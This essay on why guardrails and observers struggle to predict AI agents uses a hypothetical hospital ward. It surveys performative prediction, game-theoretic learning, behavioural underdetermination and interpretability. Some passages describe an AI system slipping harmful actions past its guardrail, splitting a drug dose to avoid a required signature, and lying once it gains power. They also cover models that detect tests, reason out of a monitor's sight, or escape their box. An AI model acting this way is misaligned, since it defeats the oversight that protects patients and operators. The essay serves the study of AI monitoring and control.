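Under this reply, prediction depends partly on computing power, and a guardrail has an advantage if the hospital can hold an action until A has finished. But the reply assumes that the agent has to calculate the forecast for itself, and a guardrail reveals part of its forecast whenever it allows or blocks something. A is protected here because B sees the verdict only after proposing an action, and cannot substitute a different one without another check. B can use what it has learned only in its next proposal. The nurses have more freedom, because they act after the verdict and A does not check what they do.

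### Forecasting from inside the system

Dorst draws on a 2010 paper by Rummens and Cuypers, who distinguish an external predictor from an embedded one. An external predictor is outside the universe it predicts. Given the laws and the starting conditions, it can work out which forecast someone inside will feed to the device and which light the device will then turn on. Its own forecast is not an event in that universe, so the device cannot react to it.

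In a deterministic world, the laws and the starting conditions settle both an embedded predictor's forecast, F, and the light that comes on, L. This does not guarantee that F equals L, which is required for the forecast to be correct. With Dorst's device, L is always the opposite of F, so no forecast is correct. If the device instead turned on the predicted light, every forecast would be correct.

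A real predictor can come close to being external. An astronomer's calculations have a negligible effect on the orbit of Jupiter. The hospital could run A for a month, recording its forecasts without showing them to anyone or blocking any actions. Once A starts to block actions, the ward will react, and the accuracy measured in that month may not last. This is a distribution shift that A causes. A test in which A blocks actions would include the ward's reaction, but nobody would find out what the blocked actions would have done.

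Dorst notes that the device resembles the contrary program in Turing's proof about the halting problem, and that Gijsbers (2021) considers this likeness relevant to solving the paradox. The likeness can't be the whole explanation, because the outcome with the two lights is easy to calculate. The predictor may know that the device will turn green if it receives the forecast "red". It could then write "green" in a sealed envelope and be right, but it cannot give the device a forecast that stays correct.

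### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

Scriven thought that an agent could defy probability forecasts just as easily. If the predictor forecasts that the agent will choose from the first half of its options *r* percent of the time, the agent can do so 100 − *r* percent of the time. This strategy fails when *r* is 50, because the agent then does what was forecast.

There is often a public forecast that stays correct after people react to it. Two papers from 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events* by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* by Herbert Simon, show that such a forecast exists if people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in what they do.

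Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of an event after someone publishes the forecast *p*. The forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Since *f*(*p*) is a probability, *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* is 0 and at most zero when *p* is 1. If *f* has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, so that forecast is correct. For forecasts of several quantities, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

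Suppose A tells the ward each evening how likely it is that someone will give a blood thinner that night without the pharmacist's signature. Suppose also that the staff are more careful when the forecast is higher, and that the chance of a violation after forecast *p* is 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 0.6 is wrong, because it lowers the chance to 0.3. The correct forecast satisfies *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, so *p* = 0.4.

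A false forecast can be safer than a correct one. If A published a forecast of 1, the chance of a violation would fall to 0.1. Publishing correct forecasts therefore leads to more violations than publishing a forecast of 1 every evening, at least until the staff stop believing the forecasts.

Now suppose the target commits the violation exactly when the forecast *p* is below 0.5. A forecast of 0.3 makes the violation certain, and a forecast of 0.7 prevents it. No forecast is correct, because any forecast below 0.5 makes the chance of a violation 1, and any other forecast makes it 0.

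A guardrail creates a jump like this by design. Suppose it blocks any action with a forecast risk of 1 percent or more, and a certain action would cause harm 5 percent of the time if allowed. If A forecasts a 5 percent chance of harm, the guardrail blocks the action and the chance becomes zero. If A forecasts zero, the action goes ahead and the chance is 5 percent. A can avoid this by forecasting the chance of harm *if the guardrail allowed the action*, which is 5 percent whether or not the guardrail blocks it.

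A drawback of this solution is that when A blocks an action, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The hospital could find out by letting a random sample of blocked actions through, which might be acceptable for booking scans but not for doses of blood thinner. The forecast also still has to account for how staff behave once they know that A approved a change, including any added risk if approval makes them less careful.

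### Retraining a predictor on a world that reacts

In practice, A's makers won't know the function *f*. They will train A on past data, deploy it, and retrain it on what happens. In the example with 0.6 − 0.5*p*, a first forecast of 0.6 leads to violations on 30 percent of nights. After retraining, A forecasts 0.3, which leads to violations on 45 percent of nights. The next forecasts are 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125. The forecast's distance from 0.4 halves each time.

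Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this process in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts, and they proved that repeated retraining settles down if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, while γ and β describe the shape of the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. For a single forecast *p* and squared error, the condition is that the slope of *f* stays between −1 and 1, where *f*(*p*) is the chance of a violation after the forecast is made. If *f*(*p*) were 0.8 − *p*, the slope would be −1. A forecast of 0.4 would still be correct, but retraining from 0.6 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.6 forever.

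When retraining does settle, the model is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. Another model might have lower error because it makes people behave more predictably. This is a problem if training rewards A for accuracy.

Suppose warnings make the staff anxious and more likely to take shortcuts, so that a forecast of *p* makes the chance of a violation 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only correct forecast is then 0.5. If *q* is the actual chance, the expected squared error is (*q* − *p*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is 0.25 for the correct forecast but only 0.1 for a forecast of 0 or 1, because the result is then much less uncertain. A predictor that minimises its expected error will therefore avoid the correct forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same expected error, but a forecast of 0 leads to violations on 10 percent of nights and a forecast of 1 leads to violations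 on 90 percent.

In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that the usual ways of rewarding accuracy generally have this fault. For yes-or-no events, they found rewards that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a correct one, as long as the forecast has limited influence. They proved this is impossible for events with more than two outcomes. Bengio and colleagues plan to keep the consequences of a predictor's answers out of its training, aiming to remove the incentive to steer. But a predictor trained this way also gets no direct feedback about how the ward reacts to its answers.

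### Two players who learn from each other

Prediction can fail even if nobody reveals a forecast and each side sees only the other's past actions, as Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. Their example is matching pennies, a game in which two players each put down a coin at the same time. The matcher wins if both coins show the same side, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. When the prize is a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. Neither player can then predict the next coin, but both can know the probabilities, which is all Foster and Young require of a predictor.

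They then replace the dollar with treats. If both coins show heads, the mismatcher buys the matcher an ice cream, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If the coins differ, the matcher buys the mismatcher either a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. They play once a day, and their tastes never change.

Suppose the mismatcher's recent coins lead the matcher to expect tails. The matcher then plays tails for certain. If the mismatcher is a good predictor, they foresee this and play heads, so the matcher's forecast was wrong. Both forecasts can be right only if at least one player is choosing at random. But a perfectly rational player does that only if heads and tails are exactly equally attractive. If the mismatcher thinks the matcher will play heads with probability 0.127, this requires

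0.127 *u*(buy ice cream) + 0.873 *u*(get chips) = 0.127 *u*(get coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy milkshake)

where *u* is how much the mismatcher values each result. The left side is the value of playing heads and the right side is the value of playing tails. The players' tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, and on any given day there are only finitely many forecasts that the mismatcher could have reached. The probability of an exact match is therefore zero, and every day at least one player makes a bad forecast.

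This example assumes that the players care only about today's treat, but the theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It applies to two-player games with finitely many options in which one side's gain is the other's loss and, in every equilibrium, both players choose at random among all their options. Each payoff includes a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous range, and each player knows only their own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational, value later payoffs at least somewhat less than earlier ones, and learn only from the actions they see. For almost all payoffs, it is then certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever their initial beliefs and methods of learning. "Never learns" means that the average squared error of the player's forecasts does not shrink to zero.

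The proof starts by assuming that both players learn to predict. Over a long stretch of good forecasts, neither can expect to win much, because their gains and losses nearly cancel out and each can roughly break even by tossing a coin. If one player were almost certain to choose heads, the other would foresee it and make a large gain, contradicting the claim that neither can expect to win much. So both must choose at random throughout the stretch, which again requires an exact balance that has zero probability.

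In the published abstract, the forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities "a positive fraction of the time". Another version of the abstract has "in almost every time period" instead, which is more than the theorem proves.

This result depends largely on the assumption that players are perfectly rational. A perfectly rational player switches from always heads to always tails as soon as tails becomes better by any amount, the same kind of jump as at *p* = 0.5. People who are nearly indifferent are less consistent, and language models usually choose their outputs partly at random. If behaviour changes gradually as payoffs change, forecasts that are right for both sides can exist, although the players may still fail to find them.

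### Is a guardrail an outside observer?

Foster and Young's result covers only forecasts by the players themselves. An observer may still notice regular patterns. For example, if each player assumes that the other will keep to their past frequencies and plays the best response, the long-run share of heads approaches its equilibrium value. An observer could then forecast that share well, which is the easiest of the four forecasting tasks. An observer who also knew the players' tastes and how they learn might forecast individual coins, since the players would have no reason to react to the forecasts.

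A is an observer in this sense if it only keeps a log that B never sees. A guardrail is not an observer, because B sees its verdicts and can adapt to them. If B also benefits from getting harmful actions past A, their interaction resembles a game of matching pennies, in which A tries to block exactly the harmful actions.

Unlike a player in matching pennies, A sees the proposed action before it has to decide, and a player who saw the other coin first would always win. The feedback loop is therefore a threat mainly where the proposal doesn't reveal what matters, such as whether B will follow one harmless-looking note with a second that makes the pair dangerous.

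The staff are also not A's opponents. A night nurse who wants to avoid a double dose has no reason to stop checking with the evening nurse because A forecasts that check. The theorem's main condition, that one side's gain is the other's loss, fits an AI system working against its guardrail much better than it fits the nurses. Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game whose payoffs receive normally distributed random changes, but for these games they prove only that prediction fails with some positive probability, which could be small.

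### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer reached a more hopeful result in a 1993 paper that Foster and Young discuss. Rational players will learn to predict each other if each begins with beliefs that give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other really uses. Such beliefs are said to contain a *grain of truth*.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose A considers a list of possible models of the ward and gives the correct one, which is deterministic, an initial probability of one in a million. If A updates by Bayes' rule, the product of the probabilities it gave to everything that later happened can never fall below one in a million. Each time something happens that A gave a 1 percent probability, the product shrinks by a factor of a hundred. So A can be surprised in this way at most three times, however long it runs. But the surprises could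 come at any time, and one of them could be the double dose.

The difficulty is making sure that the predictor's hypotheses include the truth. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other tosses a biased coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each then responds by playing heads with certainty on some days and tails with certainty on others. Neither is tossing a biased coin, so both have ruled out what the other is doing. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a broad set of strategies that includes the best responses of players who hold beliefs about that same set. The set of all computable strategies is not enough, because an ideal predictor that considers every program is not computable and so is not among the programs it considers.

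Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", even for programs that consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) show in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* how an oracle that can randomise its answers handles a program built to contradict it. The program queries the oracle on whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would therefore be wrong. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is consistent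 with the oracle's answer. This is not much help for safety, because the predictor can only give even odds on what the program will do.

The solution doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem. If their players' beliefs contained a grain of truth, the players would learn to predict each other. The theorem therefore implies that, for almost all the payoffs it covers, at least one player's beliefs lack a grain of truth.

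Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent considers possible universes that include itself, giving simpler ones a higher starting probability, and predicts both its own actions and what it will observe. It also learns about others from its own choices, because agents with similar programs tend to act alike. Its forecasts almost certainly approach the true probabilities over time in any universe its beliefs cover, including universes with other agents of the same kind.

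This avoids the endless chain of "I predict that you predict that I predict". The agents consult an oracle whose answers are already consistent with how everyone will use them, so they don't need to simulate one another step by step. Meulemans and colleagues compare this to a neural network trained on records of agents predicting each other. The network returns a forecast without running through the chain, although the forecast may be wrong.

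No computer can run these ideal agents exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a program can approach a reflective oracle's answers in the limit, which means its answers get closer to the oracle's as it keeps running. But there may be no way to tell how close they are at any given moment, so a guardrail that has to decide about a ten o'clock dose may not be able to tell when its answer is accurate enough to use.

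Meulemans and colleagues also expect that practical versions, such as neural networks, will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much this would reduce accuracy. Their proofs require all the agents to share an oracle. On the ward, A, the AI system and every nurse would have to rely on the same source of forecasts about one another. The nurses have no such source, and the hospital cannot check whether any of the possibilities A considers correctly describes how the nurses will respond to A.

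## What observed behaviour cannot reveal about new situations

Some of the difficulty would remain even if nobody on the ward reacted to A. Suppose A only observes, and has a full record of the AI system's actions for a year. Before moving a dose, the AI system reads both the chart and the stock count of the drug cupboard, and the two agreed on every night of that year. The system may have learned to rely on the chart or on the count, and both rules fit the record. Then a nurse gives a dose without charting it. A system that relies on the count does not move the next dose, while one that relies on the chart moves it to ten o'clock. A has plenty of data on charts, cupboards and doses, but its record includes no night on which the two rules led to different actions.

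Philosophers say that such a record *underdetermines* the rule behind it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much a record does determine when an AI agent has learned a model of its surroundings and chooses the action that is best according to that model.

### Grounded agents

They describe the world and the agent's picture of it with a *structural causal model*, which lists the relevant variables and gives each one a function that sets its value from other variables and from unobserved background factors. We can work out the effect of a drug that holds a patient's blood pressure at a set level by replacing the function for blood pressure with a constant and leaving the other functions unchanged. The agent's model only has to reproduce the agent's choices, so it need not be stored inside the agent in this form.

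An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision there. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision *d*, where V stands for all the variables, P for the real probabilities and P̂ for the model's. The observer knows these probabilities too, as well as the utility Y, a score between 0 and 1 that the agent tries to maximise.

After the environment changes, the agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because another decision is better in every model that fits the record. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the excluded decisions include all the dangerous ones.

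### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure Z is either 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type, in the record and according to two models that the system might have learned.

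| Type | Z in the record | Works in the record | Works with Z fixed at 1, first model | Works with Z fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 only | neither | 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | 1 only | 0 only |

Both models match the record exactly, but they would lead the system to choose different treatments for patients on the second drug. In the first model, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.8 and treatment 0 has 0.2, so the system would choose treatment 1. In the second, treatment 0 has an expected benefit of 0.8 and treatment 1 has 0.4, so the system would choose treatment 0.

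No analysis of the record can tell the observer which treatment is better, because each is better in some model that fits the record. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40 percent of patients, already had Z = 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half, which adds 0.2 to treatment 1's lead in overall success rate. Nobody has seen the other 60 percent with Z = 1. If treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, treatment 1 ends up 0.4 behind overall. In the opposite case, it ends up 0.8 ahead.

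The same gap affects forecasts of what a treatment will do. If A learned about the treatments from this record, A might have learned either model, and the hospital couldn't find out which by testing A on more patients of the same kind.

### When an observer can rule out an action

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this calculation. Suppose an intervention fixes Z at *z*, and the agent sees some further information *c* before it decides. The observer can rule out a decision *d′* if and only if some other decision *d* satisfies

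lowest(d) > highest(d′)

where

lowest(d) = m(d) q(d) / (q(d) + r(d))

highest(d′) = (m(d′) q(d′) + r(d′)) / (q(d′) + r(d′))

All three quantities come from the record. Among the cases that followed decision *d*, q(d) is the share in which the agent saw *c* and Z was already *z*, m(d) is the average score in those cases, and r(d) is the share in which Z had some other value. The first formula gives the lowest average score that *d* could have after the intervention in any model that fits the record, and the second gives the highest that *d′* could have. The two values differ because models that fit the record can differ on the cases that r(d) counts. If no *d* satisfies the inequality, there are always two models that fit the record where *d′* is worse than the alternatives in only one of them.

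When there is no further information *c*, both denominators equal 1. In the medical example, lowest(1) is 0.4 and highest(0) is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so treatment 0 remains possible. Lowest(0) is 0.2 and highest(1) is 1, so treatment 1 also remains possible.

Now suppose that 90 percent of the patients in the record already had Z = 1, and that treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Then lowest(1) is 0.9 and highest(0) is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. Treatment 1 is better in every model that fits the record, so the observer can be sure what the system will choose for patients on the second drug, even if nobody has tried the combination. With these success rates, the observer can be sure whenever more than two-thirds of the patients in the record had Z = 1.

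### Weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumptions one at a time. The next table shows how far ahead each treatment is in the model least favourable to it. A positive number would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means the record gives no information.

| Situation | Treatment 1, worst case | Treatment 0, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, second drug fixes Z at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
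| The same, but the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the agent pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90 percent of the good results | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Grounded agent, older patients: Z = 1 becomes more common (from 40 to 90 percent) for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Grounded agent, something about Z changes and nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

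The last row holds however long the record is. If the agent learns that the causes of some variable have changed, but not how, the observer can't exclude any decision. This situation is common in hospitals. For example, when a ward replaces its charting software, staff know that recording habits will change, but not exactly how.

The third row concerns an agent whose real goal differs from the score its developers measure. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, both worst cases fall to −1. An agent that ignores small differences in benefit is also harder to predict, because the observer can rule out an option only if the other is better by some margin.

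If the system had also learned correctly from patients who took the second drug, the observer would know its choice. Some knowledge of the causes can also narrow the range, for instance knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once a third variable is accounted for. All these results assume that the observer has a complete list of the relevant variables and of the decisions available to the agent.

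### Beliefs about fairness and harm

A hospital might also want to know whether the AI system "believes" that its decisions are unfair or harmful. A belief here is a probability that follows from the system's model. One common definition of fairness compares a patient's expected outcome with what it would have been if the same patient had belonged to another group.

Suppose patients in one group recover 70 percent of the time after a certain decision. The agent's model could imply that the same patients, had they belonged to the other group, would have recovered anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the time. The difference could then be anywhere from −70 to +30 percentage points. Whatever the record contains, the range is 100 points wide and includes zero. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that an agent considers its decision unfair, or that it considers the decision even roughly fair.

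Behaviour reveals a little more about harm. Bellot and colleagues define a treatment as harming a patient who would have done better with the alternative. If 70 percent of patients recover with a new treatment and 50 percent with the old one, the new treatment may harm nobody, or it may harm as many as 30 percent, if everyone who fails to recover with it would have recovered with the old one. An agent that knows both recovery rates exactly could believe that the share of patients harmed is anywhere in that range. The paper's introduction groups harm with fairness as something that behaviour cannot reveal, but its theorem on harm does exclude some beliefs.

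### Learning more by experiment

An observer who can choose the situations an agent faces learns more than one who only watches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal by experimenting in this way. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, always picks the best option and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can design those environments.

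Experiments can also reveal what an agent has learned about the world. Richens, Everitt and Abel proved that if an agent can achieve many different goals, each a chain of *n* smaller ones, its choices reveal the probabilities of what happens next in its environment, with an error that shrinks like 1/√*n*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this result and notes that it holds even for agents that usually fail. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) improves the rate to (log *n*)/*n* and needs far fewer goals, although their number still grows exponentially with *n*.

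These methods work only if the agent is competent enough at the goals the observer sets. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when it isn't, an observer can recover a model that explains everything the agent did and is still wrong about the world. The main difficulty is often with rare events, such as an unrecorded dose, and with bottlenecks, which are situations the agent must pass through to reach others.

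In Richens, Everitt and Abel's result, the observer already knows the agent's goals. *Math for AI safety* points out that if the goals are also unknown, behaviour can't reveal both the goals and the model without further assumptions. For example, the AI system may leave a dose alone because it aims to prevent double doses and its model implies that the patient has already had this one. Or it may do so because it aims only to finish early and its model implies that moving a dose takes too long.

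### Can tests ever exclude misaligned behaviour?

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much broader conclusion, that researchers can never reliably establish that a language model is aligned. A model that seems to have learned to tell humans the truth might instead have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. Both rules produce the same answers until that moment. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one, so infinitely many misaligned rules fit whatever testers see. No safety test can give a model real power over humanity to find out what it would do.

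The number of models that fit the record matters less than whether any of them leads to the dangerous action. The observer doesn't need to know which one is right. In the version of the medical example where 90 percent of patients already had Z = 1, infinitely many models still fit the record, but all of them favour treatment 1.

However, Bellot and colleagues can rule out actions only because they assume that the agent has a fixed goal related to a measurable score. A rule that switches from honesty to lying violates this assumption. Without the assumption, their results match Arvan's conclusion that a record of behaviour does not rule out any action.

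But this applies to everything, not just AI. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman observed that every emerald found so far is green, but also "grue", which means green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Nobody expects emeralds found after that date to be blue. As with Worden's calculator, this confidence comes partly from knowing how the thing works. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether training was likely to produce a rule that, like "grue", changes under some condition.

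A change in behaviour on an arbitrary date seems unlikely, because it would need extra machinery that training doesn't reward. A change that depends on having power is a more serious possibility, because a system with goals of its own would have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it. Arvan also notes that language models can detect when they are being tested. These are good reasons to distrust behavioural tests of a capable model, but they depend on how models learn, not on how many rules fit the observed behaviour.

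The article's proposed solution is to treat AI systems as societies treat people, with police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour. This depends on predicting how a system will respond to deterrence, and the evidence for that prediction would also come from the system's past behaviour.

### How far opening the box would help

If an investigator could read the medical system's inner model, the problem with the two treatments would disappear. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out which algorithms a neural network uses by studying its connections and internal activity. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that success should let people predict a network's behaviour even on arbitrary inputs, a standard they consider the field still some distance from meeting.

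Arvan argues that this research, like testing, fails because investigators can examine a network in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet. But they can also change a single value inside the network and see what happens to the output. This can distinguish between two rules that have always produced the same behaviour.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms improves forecasts of its behaviour. In one of their tasks, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct decides whether an item's price lies within a given range. Earlier research had identified the steps the model uses to do this. Huang and colleagues copied the internal values for these steps from a new question into the network while it processed questions it had already answered correctly.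 If the output changed to match the model's answer to the new question, they predicted that this answer was correct.

They compared this method with using the model's own confidence, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. When they changed the currency format, the score for confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.63, and the score for their method fell from 0.91 to 0.86. Their method did best in eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

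In all these tests, the researchers knew the task and at least part of how the model solved it, and the changes didn't affect the correct answer. On familiar questions from a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, where they understood little of the mechanism, the method did no better than the model's confidence. It is harder to predict what an AI system will do when the chart and the cupboard don't match, because the right action depends on what has changed.

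Looking inside a network can also leave more than one explanation that fits the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then checked every part of the network that might do this on its own. It found 85 parts that did so perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a combination of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. This gave more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other. The same search on networks of different sizes never found one with a single explanation of this kind, though networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations.

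Whether this matters depends on what the explanations are for. As Méloux and colleagues say, someone who only wants good predictions could accept any explanation that provides them. Their network has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so there are no new situations in which the explanations could give different predictions. A language model keeps receiving new inputs, and two explanations that give the same predictions for every tested input may give different ones for the next, as the two medical models do.

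Some explanations of how a network works may have no basis. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks that have random connections and have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

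Two leading laboratories have since become less ambitious about explaining networks fully. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the interpretability team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

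One reason for the change is that monitoring a model by its outputs and written reasoning may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses monitors that read a model's internal activity, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

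A monitor like this could help a guardrail judge the current action, for example by detecting that the AI system has ignored the stock count. It would not show what the system will do in every possible situation. On the ward, it would also cover only part of B, because nobody can inspect the night nurse's reasons for trusting the chart.

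## Actions and concepts the predictor has no description for

The results by Bellot and colleagues assume a complete list of the relevant variables and of the actions open to the agent. Nobody can write such a list for a hospital ward, because nurses invent workarounds and an AI system that learns may find shortcuts that A's makers never thought of. A can miss these workarounds and shortcuts in three different ways.

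Suppose A forecasts what the staff will do by choosing among forty actions that its makers found in last year's records. Then a nurse who is too busy to chart a dose puts a green sticker on the patient's wristband instead. The regular staff soon learn what the sticker means, but an agency nurse doesn't, and gives the dose again. A could not forecast the sticker because it is outside A's *outcome space*, the set of events to which A assigns probabilities. If A worked with sentences instead, its outcome space would be much larger and would include "the nurse puts a green sticker on the wristband." But A might give that sentence a tiny probability, and might not connect the sticker with the dose.

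A may also predict an action exactly but lack the concept it needs to recognize the action as dangerous. Suppose the hospital requires a pharmacist's signature for any dose of blood thinner above 10 milligrams. Signatures take time, and the AI system's training rewarded it for finishing the round early, so it has learned to enter a 12-milligram dose as two 6-milligram doses. A predicts every keystroke of both entries and lets them through, because the harms it checks for include double doses, missed doses and wrong drugs, but not splitting a dose to avoid a signature. More data on what the AI system types wouldn't help, since A already predicts that perfectly.

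Finally, A may have every description it needs but too little time to search through them. If the AI system has 50 possible actions at each step, there are 50^10, or about 10^17, plans of ten steps. Some of these plans may combine ten harmless-looking actions into a double dose. A would recognise the danger if it examined one of them, but examining all 10^17 plans would take about 3,000 years at a million plans a second. Faster computers would help with this search, but not with the sticker or the split dose.

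### Can anyone foresee an idea?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
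3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So theories such as Marx's, which claim to have found the laws of history, fail.

McDonough illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from trends in population and resources. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food.

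The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already know it. Alasdair MacIntyre makes the same point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age conversation. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, and the first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The first person has now invented the wheel by describing it, so the prediction can no longer come true.

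Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, then nobody has it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers because nobody can know the answers they don't know. It accepts that people have made many discoveries nobody anticipated and will probably make more, but this is a conclusion from experience, whereas Popper claimed to have a logical proof.

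The argument about the wheel shows only that nobody can state the content of an idea before having it. The Stone Age speaker could still have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones, without inventing one. As Mises Wire mentions, some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Similarly, A could predict that busy nurses will find some way of marking doses outside the chart, even if it has no concept of a sticker. That prediction would be enough for the hospital to ask each shift how it keeps track of doses.

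The argument doesn't apply to a predictor that already has the idea. A teacher can often predict what a pupil is about to discover. Popper's more formal proof has the same limit, since it concerns a predictor's own future results. According to the 1957 preface, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, it applies to any scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine". The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the later book *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. But A has to predict B. If A already has the concept of splitting a dose and the AI system hasn't learned to do it yet, Popper's proof doesn't rule out A predicting it. The proof matters when B develops the concept before A does, because A would then have to know in advance what A itself will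 learn later.

Popper also made an exception for conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will follow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, for Popper, long-range predictions without an "if" work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system meets these conditions, which society does not. A guardrail predicts what will happen if it allows an action. This prediction is conditional, so Popper's argument doesn't rule it out, but it may still be wrong if the outcome depends on an idea that a nurse won't have until next week.

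### When seeing the plan is not enough

A guardrail has to recognise the AI system's dangerous ideas but doesn't have to foresee them, because it sees each proposal before it takes effect. The difference between recognising and foreseeing separates two forms of a concept that *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) applies to advanced AI. An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do.

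A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because the novice can't imagine every move it might play. Off the board, the novice can contain it easily, knowing that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. If a tic-tac-toe player can affect only the game, people can contain even a perfect one, because they can learn to play perfectly too. Yudkowsky imagines a player without that limit, which uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

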